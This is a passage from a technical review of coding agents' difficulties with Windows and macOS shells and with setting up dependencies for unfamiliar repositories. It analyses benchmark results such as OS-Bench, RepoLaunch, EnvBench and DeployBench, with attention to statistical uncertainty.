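| `python -c 'print("ok")'` | `ok` | `ok` | `NameError: name 'ok' is not defined` |

Only the Windows error for `sed` identifies the real problem. On macOS, `sed -i` requires a backup suffix, so it takes the substitution as the suffix and tries to run the file name as an editing command. zsh treats `.[dev]` as a filename pattern and stops when no file matches. In the last row, PowerShell drops the inner quotation marks, so Python receives `print(ok)`. An agent that sees the `NameError` will probably look for a bug in its Python code, even though the code is correct.

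### Commands, paths and files on Windows

In bash, a backslash before a quotation mark keeps it inside a string, but PowerShell uses a backtick for this, so bash commands with nested quotes often break there. The bash syntax for setting a variable for a single command also fails. Given `DEBUG=1 pytest`, PowerShell looks for a program called `DEBUG=1`.

The version of PowerShell also matters. Version 5.1 comes with Windows and rejects `&&`, the usual way to chain commands in bash. Version 7, which users have to install separately, accepts `&&` and, since 7.3, also keeps the inner quotes in the Python example. An agent can check which version it has by printing `$PSVersionTable`.

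PowerShell on Windows defines some Linux command names as aliases for its own commands. For example, `rm -rf build` runs `Remove-Item`, which fails with an error because it has no parameter named `rf`. This mistake is easy to notice and fix. Pipelines are more dangerous because PowerShell passes objects between commands, while bash passes text. To list files with "config" in their names, a Linux user might type `ls | grep config`. The PowerShell command that looks most similar, `ls | Select-String config`, searches the contents of the files instead, because `ls` outputs file objects rather than names. It produces no error, so the agent may act on a plausible list of the wrong files.

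Windows paths start with a drive letter and use backslashes, which many languages treat as escape characters. In Python, the string `"C:\new\test.txt"` contains a line break (`\n`) and a tab (`\t`). Opening it on Windows gives `OSError: [Errno 22] Invalid argument: 'C:\new\test.txt'`. The path looks correct in the message because Python displays the line break and tab as `\n` and `\t`. Forward slashes avoid the problem and work in most Windows programs.

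Some Linux shell habits fail on Windows. Agents often add `2>/dev/null` to discard error messages, but Windows has no `/dev/null`, so PowerShell tries to write to a real file and reports that it can't find part of the path `C:\dev\null`. In cmd.exe, the older Windows shell, running `cd D:\work` from drive C prints nothing and leaves the shell on drive C, so the agent's next command runs in the wrong folder.

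An encoding mistake can cause an error many steps later. PowerShell 5.1 saves the output of `>` as UTF-16, while most development tools expect UTF-8. An agent that writes a settings file this way gets no error, but a Python program that later reads the file as UTF-8 crashes on its first byte. Python's defaults can cause a similar problem. In versions before 3.15, a script that prints a check mark may work in a terminal but fail with a `UnicodeEncodeError` when a harness captures its output, because Python uses an older Windows encoding for captured output that lacks the character.

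Windows programs traditionally end a line with a carriage return and a line feed, while Linux programs use only the line feed. By default, Git for Windows converts files to Windows line endings when it checks them out. An editing tool that searches for an exact block of text can then fail to find it, even though the block looks identical on screen. An agent can get around this by rewriting the whole file with Linux endings, but the resulting patch may change every line.

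Windows also usually prevents programs from deleting or replacing a file that another program has open. On Linux, an agent can upgrade a package while a test server is still using it. On Windows, the upgrade may stop with "Access is denied" because the server has one of the package's compiled files open. The message looks like a permissions problem, so an agent might ask the user for administrator rights when it only needs to stop its own server.

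### BSD tools and zsh on macOS

macOS is harder to notice as a different system because many Linux commands work there unchanged. The `sed` example fails loudly, but a common variant, `sed -i -e 's/debug/info/' app.conf`, makes the edit and takes `-e` as the backup suffix. This leaves an extra file named `app.conf-e` in the repository, where the agent may include it in the patch. The usual macOS form, `sed -i ''`, fails on Linux. Writing `sed -i.bak` works on both, provided the agent deletes the backup afterwards.

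GNU `date` prints tomorrow's date with `date -d tomorrow +%F`, but the BSD version on macOS needs `date -v+1d +%F`. BSD `grep` lacks the `-P` option, which turns on Perl-style search patterns. Stock macOS has also long lacked `timeout`, which stops a command after a set time, and `nproc`, which counts processors. It has no `/proc` folder, where Linux programs read details of memory and running processes, and no `apt-get` for installing software.

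zsh accepts most of bash's syntax, but it treats variables differently. Suppose an agent stores two test files in one variable and runs them:

```
files="tests/test_a.py tests/test_b.py"
pytest $files
```

bash splits the value at the space and passes two file names. zsh passes a single long name, and pytest answers that it can't find `tests/test_a.py tests/test_b.py`. Both files exist, so an agent could easily conclude that it is in the wrong folder. Switching to bash doesn't remove every difference, because the copy that comes with macOS is version 3.2, from 2006, and lacks features that Linux scripts commonly use, such as arrays indexed by name.

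A list of these differences doesn't show how often they stop an agent from finishing its work. A strong model can usually correct a failed `sed` command in one step.

### Windows scores on real issues

*RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds repositories automatically and uses it to create SWE-bench-Live/Windows. The tasks come from GitHub issues about Windows-specific problems, and the agent works in a Windows container. The researchers started from 600 issues and kept 65 after checking the descriptions, building the projects and confirming that the human fix made at least one failing test pass.

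Three common harnesses (SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code) did not support Windows containers, so the team wrote its own, Win-agent. It has the same tools as SWE-agent, so SWE-agent's Linux scores are the closest comparison. The Linux column below is an average over six programming languages on the companion set, SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang.

| Model | Linux, SWE-agent | Windows, Win-agent | Difference in points |
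|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.4% | 30.0% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 26.7% | −13.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.8% | 21.7% | −13.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.0% | 20.0% | −6.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 22.7% | 20.0% | −2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.9% | 16.7% | −9.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher on Windows (30.0%) than on Linux, where it averaged about 28% in all three harnesses, although Li and colleagues write that success drops on Windows for all models. DeepSeek V3.1 also scored higher on Windows than the 18.3% it got on Linux with Claude Code.

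The Windows set is also small. The reported percentages fit 60 tasks, not 65 (30.0% is 18 of 60). With $p$ as the success rate and $n$ as the number of tasks, the usual approximate 95% interval for Claude's score is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{60}} \approx 0.30 \pm 0.12$$

The top model leads GPT-5.5 by two tasks, so their order means little. Only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped from Linux to Windows by more than the margin of error on their Windows scores, even if the Linux scores are treated as exact. The six models dropped by about 7 points on average. This is reasonable evidence that Windows work is harder for some current models, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

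The Windows and Linux sets also contain different tasks. Li and colleagues describe the Windows tasks as relatively easy to code, since many involve changing Unix paths to Windows paths or bash commands to PowerShell ones in a project that already works on Linux. If so, a model with no trouble using Windows should have scored higher on the Windows set than on the Linux one, and the 7-point drop understates the problem. However, they call this an initial observation and did not compare the difficulty of the two sets directly.

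The way agents failed fits this explanation. The researchers studied 100 failed runs to define categories and then had GPT-5.2 sort all the failed runs into them. Two categories became much more common on Windows. In one, the agent could not work out how to run the project, and in the other, its test script ran but did not reproduce the bug. Wrong or badly designed fixes became less common. These are shares of all failures, so an increase in one category forces others down, and GPT-5.2's shares differed from the human ones by up to 20%. Even so, they suggest that agents on Windows more often get stuck on running the code than on writing it. (Building the projects in the first place also succeeded somewhat less often on Windows.)

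### Moving features between Linux and Windows

*OS-BENCH* (Jin, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger benchmark from an overlapping team. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent gets a project that has lost part of its support for one operating system and has to restore that support. The tasks come from 111 projects in C, C++, C#, Go and Rust, and 91 involve Linux support and 49 Windows support.

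The researchers found the code to remove by running each project's tests on both systems and recording which lines executed. If $R^+$ is the complete repository, and $C_t$ and $C_s$ are the sets of lines that run on the target system $t$ and the source system $s$, the candidates are

$$D_t = C_t(R^+) \setminus C_s(R^+)$$

These are the lines that run only on the target. Some differ by accident, for example because a test was skipped, so a language model sorted them and people checked its choices. Another model then removed the code that depended on the system. The team deleted the repository's history so that agents couldn't recover the original code.

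libuv, a library for network and file operations, has separate code for Unix and Windows. Its developers added a setting for network broadcasts to the Unix code in January 2012 and to the Windows code two days later. Both versions call `setsockopt`, but the Windows one stores its connection under a different name and has to convert the value to another type first. A line-for-line copy of the Unix version wouldn't work on Windows.

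A patch must pass the target system's tests without breaking any test that previously passed on the source system. The best result for porting to Linux was 26.4% of 91 tasks, by Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands. The best for porting to Windows was 20.4% of 49 tasks, by GPT-5.6 Sol in Win-agent. With so few tasks, chance alone could produce this 6-point gap. The gap is much larger when only the target system's tests count. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 54.9% of tasks when porting to Linux, in Claude Code, and 26.5% when porting to Windows.

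Part of that difference comes from comparing two different harnesses. The next table uses SWE-agent for Linux, since Win-agent's tools match it most closely.

| Model | To Linux, target tests only | To Windows, target tests only | To Linux, both systems | To Windows, both systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.3% | 26.5% | 18.7% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44.0% | 22.4% | 20.9% | 10.2% |
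| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.0% | 12.2% | 11.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.8% | 22.4% | 25.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.2% | 8.2% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.6% | 8.2% | 20.9% | 4.1% |

(For Claude Sonnet 5, a task counts as solved if either of two runs solved it.)

When only the target system was counted, every model scored 10 to 31 points lower with Windows as the target. When both systems were counted, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher with Windows as the target. The consistent drop in the first two columns is the strongest published sign that agents are weaker on Windows. However, all six models attempted the same tasks, so the drop could also mean that the Windows tasks were harder.

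### Why the gap is not a measure of habit

An agent with a Linux habit would tend to do on Windows what works on Linux. Several other differences between the two directions could produce the same scores.

Restoring Windows support requires different code from restoring Linux support, even in the 29 projects that supply one task in each direction. The mix of languages also differs, with Go making up 37% of the Windows tasks and 22% of the Linux ones, and models did badly at Go in both directions. Reweighting GPT-5.6 Sol's Linux results with Claude Code to match the Windows language mix lowers its Linux score on the both-systems criterion from 24.2% to about 22%, close to its 20.4% on Windows. The usual pattern reverses in C#, where the same model solved 4 of 10 tasks towards Windows and 3 of 24 towards Linux.

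The harness is another possible cause. Changing only the harness moved Claude Sonnet 5's score towards Linux from 11.0% to 23.1%, a bigger difference than the gap between the best Linux and Windows results. Jin and colleagues used Win-agent for every Windows task, as Li and colleagues did, so a weakness in that harness would lower the Windows scores in both studies. Its prompt hints at such problems with a warning not to use `exit $LASTEXITCODE`, a PowerShell command that ends the shell with the last program's exit status, because that would end the whole run.

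The same prompt specifies PowerShell and gives the repository path as `C:\testbed`, so an agent in OS-Bench doesn't have to discover that it is on Windows. Its errors could come from missing knowledge of Windows or a strong Linux habit, but not from being unaware of the operating system. A harness on a user's laptop might provide less information, and the agent could do worse there than these scores suggest.

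Many failures had little to do with commands or shells. In 18 of 35 failed Linux runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent left at least one file with missing code untouched. In yek, one of the projects, it added checks on file permissions but never restored the code that joins a folder to a file name. In 19 of the 35 runs, including some of those 18, the agent's own testing skipped checks that the benchmark required. There is no matching review of the Windows failures, so it's unclear whether they had different causes.

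Paths and encodings don't stand out either. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the target tests in 78% of Windows tasks involving path handling and 81% of those involving encodings, compared with 73% of all Windows tasks. Only 16 tasks involved encodings, and most tasks belonged to several categories. The differences described earlier in this section clearly matter to the code an agent writes, but these figures can't show that any one of them causes most of the failures.

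Failures on the source system seem to reflect the task setup more than a Linux habit, because they were common in both directions. In the two matched harnesses, adding the source-system check removed 53% of the passing patches towards Linux and 45% of those towards Windows. Agents could run the tests only on the target system, and the instructions asked them to make those tests pass. The instructions named the source system but did not ask agents to keep the project working there. Jin and colleagues also count a patch as unsuccessful if the source-system check didn't produce a valid result, so some of the removed patches may have worked.

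A cleaner experiment would have the same model fix an ordinary bug on both systems, in code they share, with the same harness and tests. Only some prompts would include the operating system's name. Neither team has run this comparison, but OS-Bench already has working Linux and Windows environments for all 111 projects, so most of the preparation is done.

### Reports from users and claims from developers

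Records of real work include unprepared machines, which benchmarks leave out. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, mostly with Cursor, Claude Code and similar tools. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. With all operating systems counted together, malformed commands or tool calls appeared in 2.87% of the 16,118 episodes. The share was 4.32% for agents used from the command line and 2.09% for those built into code editors.

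These low percentages suggest that malformed commands seldom become developers' main complaint, but such commands may not be rare. Tang and colleagues count an episode only when the developer complains in the conversation, so a PowerShell error that the agent fixes in its next step isn't counted. If a wrong assumption about the machine leads to faulty code, the episode may be counted in another category.

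Some developers who have tried agents on Windows describe repeated trouble with quoting and UTF-8, and some prefer to run their agents in a Linux virtual machine or in WSL2, a Linux system inside Windows. These accounts help identify problems, but they are weak evidence of how common the problems are, and they may involve models that have since been replaced.

Model developers have started to address Windows in training. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes that model, released in November, as the first the company had trained to operate in Windows environments. This implies that OpenAI's earlier coding models had no such training, even though people could already use them on Windows. It is unusually direct evidence that at least one leading company had kept the operating system fixed in training.

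A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) claimed that the new model was much more effective and reliable in native Windows environments. Neither announcement includes a Windows score. The first lists results on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks, but none of them measures Windows performance separately. Neither model was in the two Windows studies above, which tested the general version of GPT-5.2 and several later models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the Windows training helped, as opposed to general improvements in the model.

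### The missing measurements for macOS

Neither benchmark includes macOS. Li and colleagues wanted to test it but found no public macOS image with a command line, which they attribute mainly to Apple's policy on publishing such images. They could test Android because its public images build on Linux. Docker on a Mac starts a Linux virtual machine, so an agent running in it still gets GNU tools and isn't tested on macOS.

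Researchers can still use real Macs or macOS virtual machines, though Apple's licence allows the virtual machines only on Apple hardware. Either option is much less convenient than starting thousands of identical containers on ordinary servers. The same obstacle affects training, so models may get little practice on macOS, even though many programmers work on Macs.

The closest thing to a macOS measurement comes from *QuoteBench* (2026), a benchmark of model-written shell commands. *QuoteBench* ran the same stored commands with GNU tools on Linux and BSD tools on macOS. Corresponding Linux and macOS results differed by at most 3.6 points for six of the eight model configurations, and by 7.1 to 12.5 points for the other two.

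In an earlier experiment, models wrote commands in live macOS sessions, and the researchers then reran them unchanged in a Linux container. The largest change in the pass rate was 8.9 points. Some models' commands did better on Linux and others did better on macOS. If every model had written Linux commands out of habit, all of them should have done at least as well on Linux. The result is therefore weak evidence against a uniform Linux habit, though its strength depends on how many of the commands used options that differ between the systems.

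*QuoteBench* keeps the command fixed, which separates the effect of the tools from the effect of the model's choices. In the replays, however, the model can't read an error and try again, as a coding agent would. An agent whose command fails on macOS may need only one extra step or may fail the whole task, and a pass rate for single commands doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

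## Installing dependencies and building an unfamiliar repository

Prepared containers give coding agents little practice at environment setup, and many attempts on unprepared repositories fail at this stage. Li and colleagues cite GitTaskBench, a benchmark that gives agents raw repositories. In 65% of its cases, the agent failed while setting up a working environment, before it reached the task.

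Their paper on RepoLaunch treats setup as a change of state. Let $B$ be a base image, such as Ubuntu with a compiler, and $P$ a sequence of commands. Then

$$S_f = \delta(B, P) \quad \text{with} \quad \varepsilon(R, S_f) = 0$$

Here $\delta$ gives the state of the machine after the commands run, and $\varepsilon$ is a check on the repository $R$ that returns 0 if the build works. During setup, the agent has to find both $B$ and $P$, whereas a prepared container is already in state $S_f$. A laptop usually has old packages and other projects' dependencies on it. The benchmarks below all start from a clean system, so they test setup without these leftovers.

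### From a fresh copy to passing tests

An agent first has to find out how the project's developers install it. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin et al., 2025) cites a survey in which 68% of developers called incomplete documentation of installation, deployment and releases a significant problem. One of the paper's test cases, the Python library tablib, has no explicit installation instructions in its README. The agent has to read `pyproject.toml`, where Python projects declare their metadata, to learn that tablib needs Python 3.9 or later and that some of its packages are optional.

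An agent can also choose a Python version that is too old or too new. One agent in the tablib test chose Python 3.8.18, which is too old, and then tried to install the packages with `apt`, Ubuntu's system package manager, but its script stopped with an error. Versions that are too new cause trouble because developers usually publish precompiled packages only for the Python versions that exist at the time. With a later version, pip may download the source code and try to compile it, producing a page of compiler errors. The agent may then spend many steps trying to fix the compiler when an older Python would have solved the problem at once.

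Packages limit each other's versions, so the installer has to find a combination that satisfies every limit. Many projects keep a lock file, which lists an exact combination that worked. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren et al., 2026) describes how Repo2Run, an earlier setup agent, went wrong on the home-automation project fhempy. The agent ran `poetry install`, a command from the Python package manager Poetry, which failed on a conflict in the locked versions. After repeating similar commands, the agent switched to plain `pip install`, which doesn't read Poetry's lock file. The installed versions then drifted from the locked ones, causing more conflicts.

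The project's own list of packages can also be incomplete. *PIPer* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2025) examined scripts that GPT-4o wrote to set up 40 repositories. In 25% of the repositories, the script missed packages that the code uses but the configuration files don't list. In 22.5%, it left out optional development packages, such as test tools. Both mistakes let the script finish normally, while bad shell syntax (10%) and unresolved version conflicts (7.5%) stopped it with an error.

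Some packages need libraries that pip can't install. When pip compiles psycopg2, which connects Python to PostgreSQL databases, it can stop with "pg_config executable not found". On Ubuntu, `apt-get install libpq-dev` fixes this. A Mac needs another source for the missing program, such as the Homebrew package manager. Research code often needs a graphics driver and a matching version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. Installing a machine-learning framework without GPU support produces no error, and in *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found agents that did this on machines with a GPU.

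Old code can require programming work before it will build. SILT, a data-storage system from 2011, relies on types that newer releases of a parallel-programming library no longer include. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4-Mini corrected some file paths and simple type names, then stopped without finishing the build. GPT-5.3-Codex got SILT running by writing a 52-line file that recreated the old types and changing eight other source files.

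Finally, the agent has to find the test command and verify the result. Verification is more reliable in a new shell, since variables the agent set with `export` disappear when the old shell closes. RepoLaunch goes further and has an agent reduce the command history to a short list of rebuild commands, which it then runs to see if they work.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so modest error rates compound. If an agent got each of six steps right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would complete the whole setup only $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$ of the time.

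### One setup, several verdicts

Researchers disagree about when a setup counts as working. Eliseeva and colleagues run pyright, a program that analyses Python code without executing it, and accept a setup only if pyright finds no missing imports. For Java and Kotlin, they compile the project instead. Repo2Run, whose benchmark contains 420 Python repositories, requires pytest to collect the tests without errors, which means loading the test files and listing the tests in them without running any. RepoLaunch requires most of the tests to pass.

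*RAT* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit. It scores a Python repository by the share of valid tests that pass, and tries to exclude from the valid tests any that fail because of bugs in the project. In SetupX, one language model examines the finished container and lists possible defects, and a second runs commands to confirm or reject each one. A single confirmed defect fails the setup. DeployBench has the most specific check, because each task has its own hidden test that runs a small version of an experiment from a research paper.

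In a hypothetical Python repository for an online shop, 22 of the 60 tests need a running PostgreSQL database. One forgotten file still imports `urllib2`, which exists only in Python 2. An agent installs every package but never starts a database, and the 38 tests that don't need one pass.

| Criterion | Used by | Verdict on the shop |
|---|---|---|
| No missing imports | Eliseeva and colleagues | Fail, because of the forgotten file |
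| Tests can be collected | Repo2Run | Pass |
| Most tests pass | Li and colleagues | Pass, unless the verifying agent considers the database tests essential |
| Share of valid tests that pass | Huang and colleagues | 63%, if all 60 tests are valid |
| No defect confirmed by a second model | Zhou and colleagues | Depends on whether the model counts the database as part of the setup |
| A chosen task gives the right output | Wang and colleagues | Fail, if the task is to place an order |

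DeployBench runs a general check for crashes, missing packages and compilation errors, then a check specific to the task. Across all 255 runs, 29% passed both. With the general check alone, 68% would have counted as successes.

A strict criterion can also reject good work. Two professional Python developers on the EnvBench team wrote setup scripts for 30 of the benchmark's repositories. All 30 scripts ran without errors, but only 20 of the resulting environments passed the pyright check. The others had obsolete imports, like the one in the shop, or imports that the code resolves at runtime, which pyright can't resolve. The realistic maximum score on the Python part of EnvBench is therefore probably closer to two thirds than to 100%.

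Zhou and colleagues compared three specialised setup tools' own signs of success with the verdicts of their own two models, and found gaps of 23 to 52 percentage points. The EnvBench agent had the largest gap, with 90% success by its own measure and 38% by the models' verdicts. They describe the 90% as the share of repositories that passed pyright, which is hard to reconcile with the original EnvBench study, where fewer than 7% of the Python repositories passed with the best agent. A newer model and a different selection of repositories could explain part of the difference. But the 90% may instead be the share of scripts that finished without an error, since Zhou and colleagues list the install command's exit status among the signals for this comparison, and 94% of the original agent's scripts finished without an error.

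### Errors that an agent can see

EnvBench was one of the first large tests of setup by itself, with 329 Python repositories and 665 in Java or Kotlin. Eliseeva and colleagues chose active projects and removed any that a simple fixed script could set up, which excluded 16% of the Python candidates and 32% of the others. They also removed projects with Docker files and repositories containing several projects. They then compared a script that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt with a script from a GPT-4o agent that could run commands and read the output. (SetupBench, another benchmark from 2025, also starts in a Linux sandbox and decides each task with a fixed command.)

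| Repositories | Script crashed, one attempt | Script crashed, agent | Setup passed, one attempt | Setup passed, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 329 in Python | 173 | 19 | 18 | 22 |
| 665 in Java or Kotlin | 540 | 118 | 57 | 196 |

The agent's best results were 6.7% for Python and 29.5% for Java and Kotlin. Access to the machine removed most of the crashes in both groups, partly because the agent's final script contained only commands that had already succeeded. The number of working setups more than tripled for Java and Kotlin but hardly changed for Python.

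A likely reason is that the remaining Python failures were silent. A Java build stops with an error that identifies the missing dependency, and the agent can run the same kind of build command that the researchers use for grading. A missing Python package produces no error until something imports it, so the Python agent could run every install command successfully and still leave dozens of imports missing. On 17% of the repositories where the comparison was possible, the GPT-4o agent left more imports missing than the simple fixed script did.

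GPT-4o is now an old model, and later results are much higher, but they come from different tests. Huang and colleagues tested their setup agent, RAT, on more than 2,500 repositories in Python, Java, Rust, JavaScript or TypeScript, and Go. It scored 63.2% on Python and improved on the general-purpose SWE-agent by an average of 36.1% across the languages. The Python score includes partial credit, and the benchmark deliberately covers easy and hard repositories, so the rise from 6.7% to 63.2% is not a measure of progress.

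Huang and colleagues also describe how the usual obstacles vary by language. Python setups often fail because of missing system libraries, Java projects have conflicts between their parts, and Rust is strict about compilers and linkers (the programs that join compiled code). JavaScript packages with compiled components depend heavily on the exact runtime version. Their test for JavaScript seems too lenient to catch much of this, since it only requires `npm install` or `yarn install` to finish without an error.

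### The starting image, the operating system and the model

RepoLaunch has the best evidence on which parts of a prepared environment an agent needs. Its first agent reads the repository and picks a base image, a second installs the dependencies, builds the code and runs the tests, and a third checks the result. The setup agent gets up to 60 steps on Linux and 90 on Windows. For the Linux tests, Li and colleagues used 152 cases in eight languages from existing SWE-bench-style benchmarks. They chose versions of each project as far apart in time as possible, so that some had very old dependencies. For the Windows tests, they used 200 cases from their own collection of Windows issues.

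The standard version of RepoLaunch starts from an image with the main language installed, has short instructions for that language, and can search the web. The next table shows how often RepoLaunch, using GPT-5, built the project when the researchers changed one of these conditions.

| Condition | Linux, 152 cases | Windows, 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| File-editing tool added | 84.9% | 68.0% |
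| No web search | 71.7% | 51.5% |
| Bare Ubuntu or Windows Server image | 67.1% | 46.0% |

The agent built 18 fewer projects on Linux and 29 fewer on Windows when it started from a bare system instead of a prepared image. It also needed more steps, 31 instead of 25 on Linux and 59 instead of 41 on Windows. Li and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the prepared images save steps and space but don't affect the success rate, which contradicts their own figures. Still, GPT-5 built about two thirds of the Linux projects with no language tools at the start, so it could evidently do much of the setup that prepared containers provide.

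The Linux and Windows cases come from different projects, so the 18-point gap in their success rates doesn't measure how much harder Windows is. The success rate also depends heavily on the sample. When the team built its Windows benchmark, RepoLaunch succeeded on 70.5% of 322 cases, 10 points higher than in the table.

For C++ on Windows, the written instructions list the installed compilers, recommend the package manager Chocolatey, and warn that installed packages often can't find each other until somebody links them by hand. Without instructions, GPT-5's success rate on Windows fell from 60.5% to 52.5%, which suggests that it lacked some of the knowledge they contain. The instructions may also have worked partly as a reminder, though, and Li and colleagues expect them to become less useful as models learn more about each language.

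RepoLaunch normally works without a file editor because the team uses it to prepare tasks for other agents, and an agent with an editor might fix the bug that a task is about. Projects that need source code changes before they will build accounted for 10% to 21% of failed builds on Linux, depending on the language. A developer's own agent can edit files, so the higher figures in the table may be a better guide to what it could do.

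Commands that ran longer than 30 minutes or ran out of memory caused 61% of the failed C and C++ builds, and Li and colleagues think more time and resources would fix most of these failures. In JavaScript and TypeScript, problems running the tests were the most common cause of failure, at 33%. On Windows, time or memory limits, dependencies, and problems running the tests each caused about a fifth of the failures. GPT-5.2 assigned most of these causes, as it did in the team's study of coding agents on Windows, so the smaller differences mean little.

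Model choice also had a large effect. In the next table, "full result" means the agent also produced commands to rebuild the project and a program to read its test output, and that these correctly identified the tests the human fix repairs. The percentages are shares of all 152 Linux cases, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Built, RepoLaunch | Built, SWE-agent | Full result, RepoLaunch | Full result, SWE-agent |
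|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.8% | 81.6% | 83.6% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.9% | 77.6% | 69.7% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 62.5% | 64.5% | 31.6% |

SWE-agent has only a shell and a file editor, yet with Claude Sonnet 5 it built slightly more projects than RepoLaunch did with GPT-5. A specialised harness seems to matter less for building as models improve. But it still makes a large difference to the full result, on which even Claude Sonnet 5 scored 31 points higher with RepoLaunch. An agent can often get a project to run once without leaving a reliable way to run it again.

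These 152 cases come from well-known projects such as Django and Redis, and models may remember how to build them. But memory can't explain everything, because RepoLaunch did about as well on projects from recent GitHub issues. It built 72% to 92% of those Linux cases, depending on the language, compared with 78.9% on the older benchmarks. The projects from recent issues are also fairly popular, with more than 1,000 stars each, so a private company repository could still be harder.

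The whole process costs about $1.70 per project, but only around $0.15 for projects that build with a single standard command. Li and colleagues considered using fixed rules for those, but about a third of the projects that looked this simple still ran into errors.

### Stopping before the setup works

DeployBench is harder than the other benchmarks because its 51 tasks use research code, some more than ten years old, on a new virtual machine without graphics drivers. The agent gets a paper and its repository and has to prepare the machine for one of the paper's experiments within 10 to 60 minutes, without using Docker. Twenty-two tasks need a GPU, and five involve building and starting a custom Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues wrote a reference script for every task, and all 51 scripts pass, so a score of 100% is achievable.

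All five models ran in the OpenHands harness. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 51.0% of the tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro 47.1%, a difference of two tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 27.5%, Grok 4.20 11.8% and GPT-5.4-Mini 7.8%. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent stopped on its own before running out of time or steps. It reported full success in 60 of these runs and partial success in 32.

GPT-5.3-Codex tried to set up AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models. It installed PyTorch and the project's own package, wrote a small test that used one component of the method, and saw it pass. It then reported success and stopped. The hidden test ran the project's actual training script, which crashed immediately because the package `huggingface_hub` was missing. The agent had tested only the parts it had just installed, so its test was unlikely to reveal that something else was missing.

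When the stronger models failed, they had generally run a meaningful test and reported success, but the test was too weak or covered the wrong thing. This was true of all 12 failures where GPT-5.3-Codex stopped by itself. A better final check would run a short version of whatever the user wants to do with the project. On a laptop, that could mean starting the web server and loading one page, as well as importing the main module.

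Successful and failed runs also differed in what the agent did after an error. In successful runs, the agent read a log or file, or changed its command, after 53% of failed commands. In failed runs it did this after only 36%, and more often it waited or tried the same thing again. (This may be partly because harder tasks produce errors that are harder to understand.)

Having a separate agent check the result may help. Human reviewers found only two incomplete builds among 100 projects that RepoLaunch's checking agent had approved. Agents did much worse in DeployBench, but RepoLaunch's standard was lower, since it required most tests to pass but didn't require any particular experiment to work.

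### Learning from earlier setups without training

Setup errors repeat across projects, so an agent could save what it learns from one repository and use it on the next. SetupX does this with a database of past problems. Each entry contains typical error messages, advice in plain language, commands to try, and a record of how often they have worked. One entry, which would have been useful for fhempy, covers a conflict in Poetry's lock file. It advises against switching to pip and suggests running Poetry again after inspecting the relevant files. Agents had used it 63 times, with 37 successes, 15 failures, and 11 unclear results.

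SetupX saves a snapshot of the container before trying a suggested fix and restores the snapshot if the fix fails. It can also undo several steps at once if an earlier fix turns out to have caused a later problem. Being able to roll back like this is an advantage of containers for setup work, because an agent that upgrades a shared library on a laptop may have no easy way to undo the change.

Zhou and colleagues tested SetupX on 100 Python repositories from EnvBench. Every system used the same model, qwen3.5-plus, including Claude Code.

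| System | Setups accepted |
|---|---|
| SetupX with the database | 92% |
| SetupX without the database | 82% |
| Claude Code | 73% |
| ExecutionAgent, a specialised setup tool | 59% |

The database entries came from runs on EnvBench's Python repositories, but the team removed all entries from the 100 test repositories. The 10-point gain therefore reflects fixes that carried over from other projects. The gain is rather uncertain because the test covered only 100 repositories, with one run each. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 10 ± 9 points.

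The gain depended on choosing the right entries. SetupX's score fell from 92% to 86% when it used the three entries most similar to the current problem instead of having a language model select from the best ten. Adding misleading entries to the database as well lowered the score to 81%, so the stored experience no longer helped. Using the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 in the standard version left the score at 92%.

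The comparison with other systems needs some caution because the same team built SetupX and designed the judging procedure. SetupX's agent also calls an internal checker that tests for some of the same problems as the final judges, and the other tools had no such checker. In a separate test, the team reviewed 22 groups of repositories that have to work together, such as a client and its server. SetupX set up six groups completely, and Qwen Code, a general coding agent, set up one. In the main test, incomplete package installation was the most common problem and occurred in about five of SetupX's eight failures.

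### Training a model to write setup scripts

Kovrigin and colleagues modified Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, to try to make it as useful for setup as much larger models. The model receives the repository's main files and a description of the machine, then writes one complete setup script without running any commands.

The training had two stages. For imitation, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote setup scripts, and the team kept 2,500 examples whose scripts had finished without an error. The small model learned to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning followed, using 228 EnvBench repositories. Running every script in its own container would have been slow and expensive, so GPT-4.1 read each script and predicted what would happen. With $\hat{e}$ as the predicted exit status and $\hat{m}$ as the predicted number of missing imports, the reward for a script $s$ was

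$$R(s) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if there is no script} \\ 0 & \text{if } \hat{e}(s) \neq 0 \\ \max\left(1 - \dfrac{\hat{m}(s)}{100},\ 0\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

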